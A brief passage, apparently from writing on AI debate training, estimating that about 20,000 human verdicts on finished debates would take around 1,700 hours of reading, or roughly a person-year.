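A small training run with human judges might be feasible. Arnesen and colleagues' method needed about 20,000 verdicts on finished debates for two rounds of training. At five minutes each, that would take around 1,700 hours of reading, or roughly a year's work for one person.
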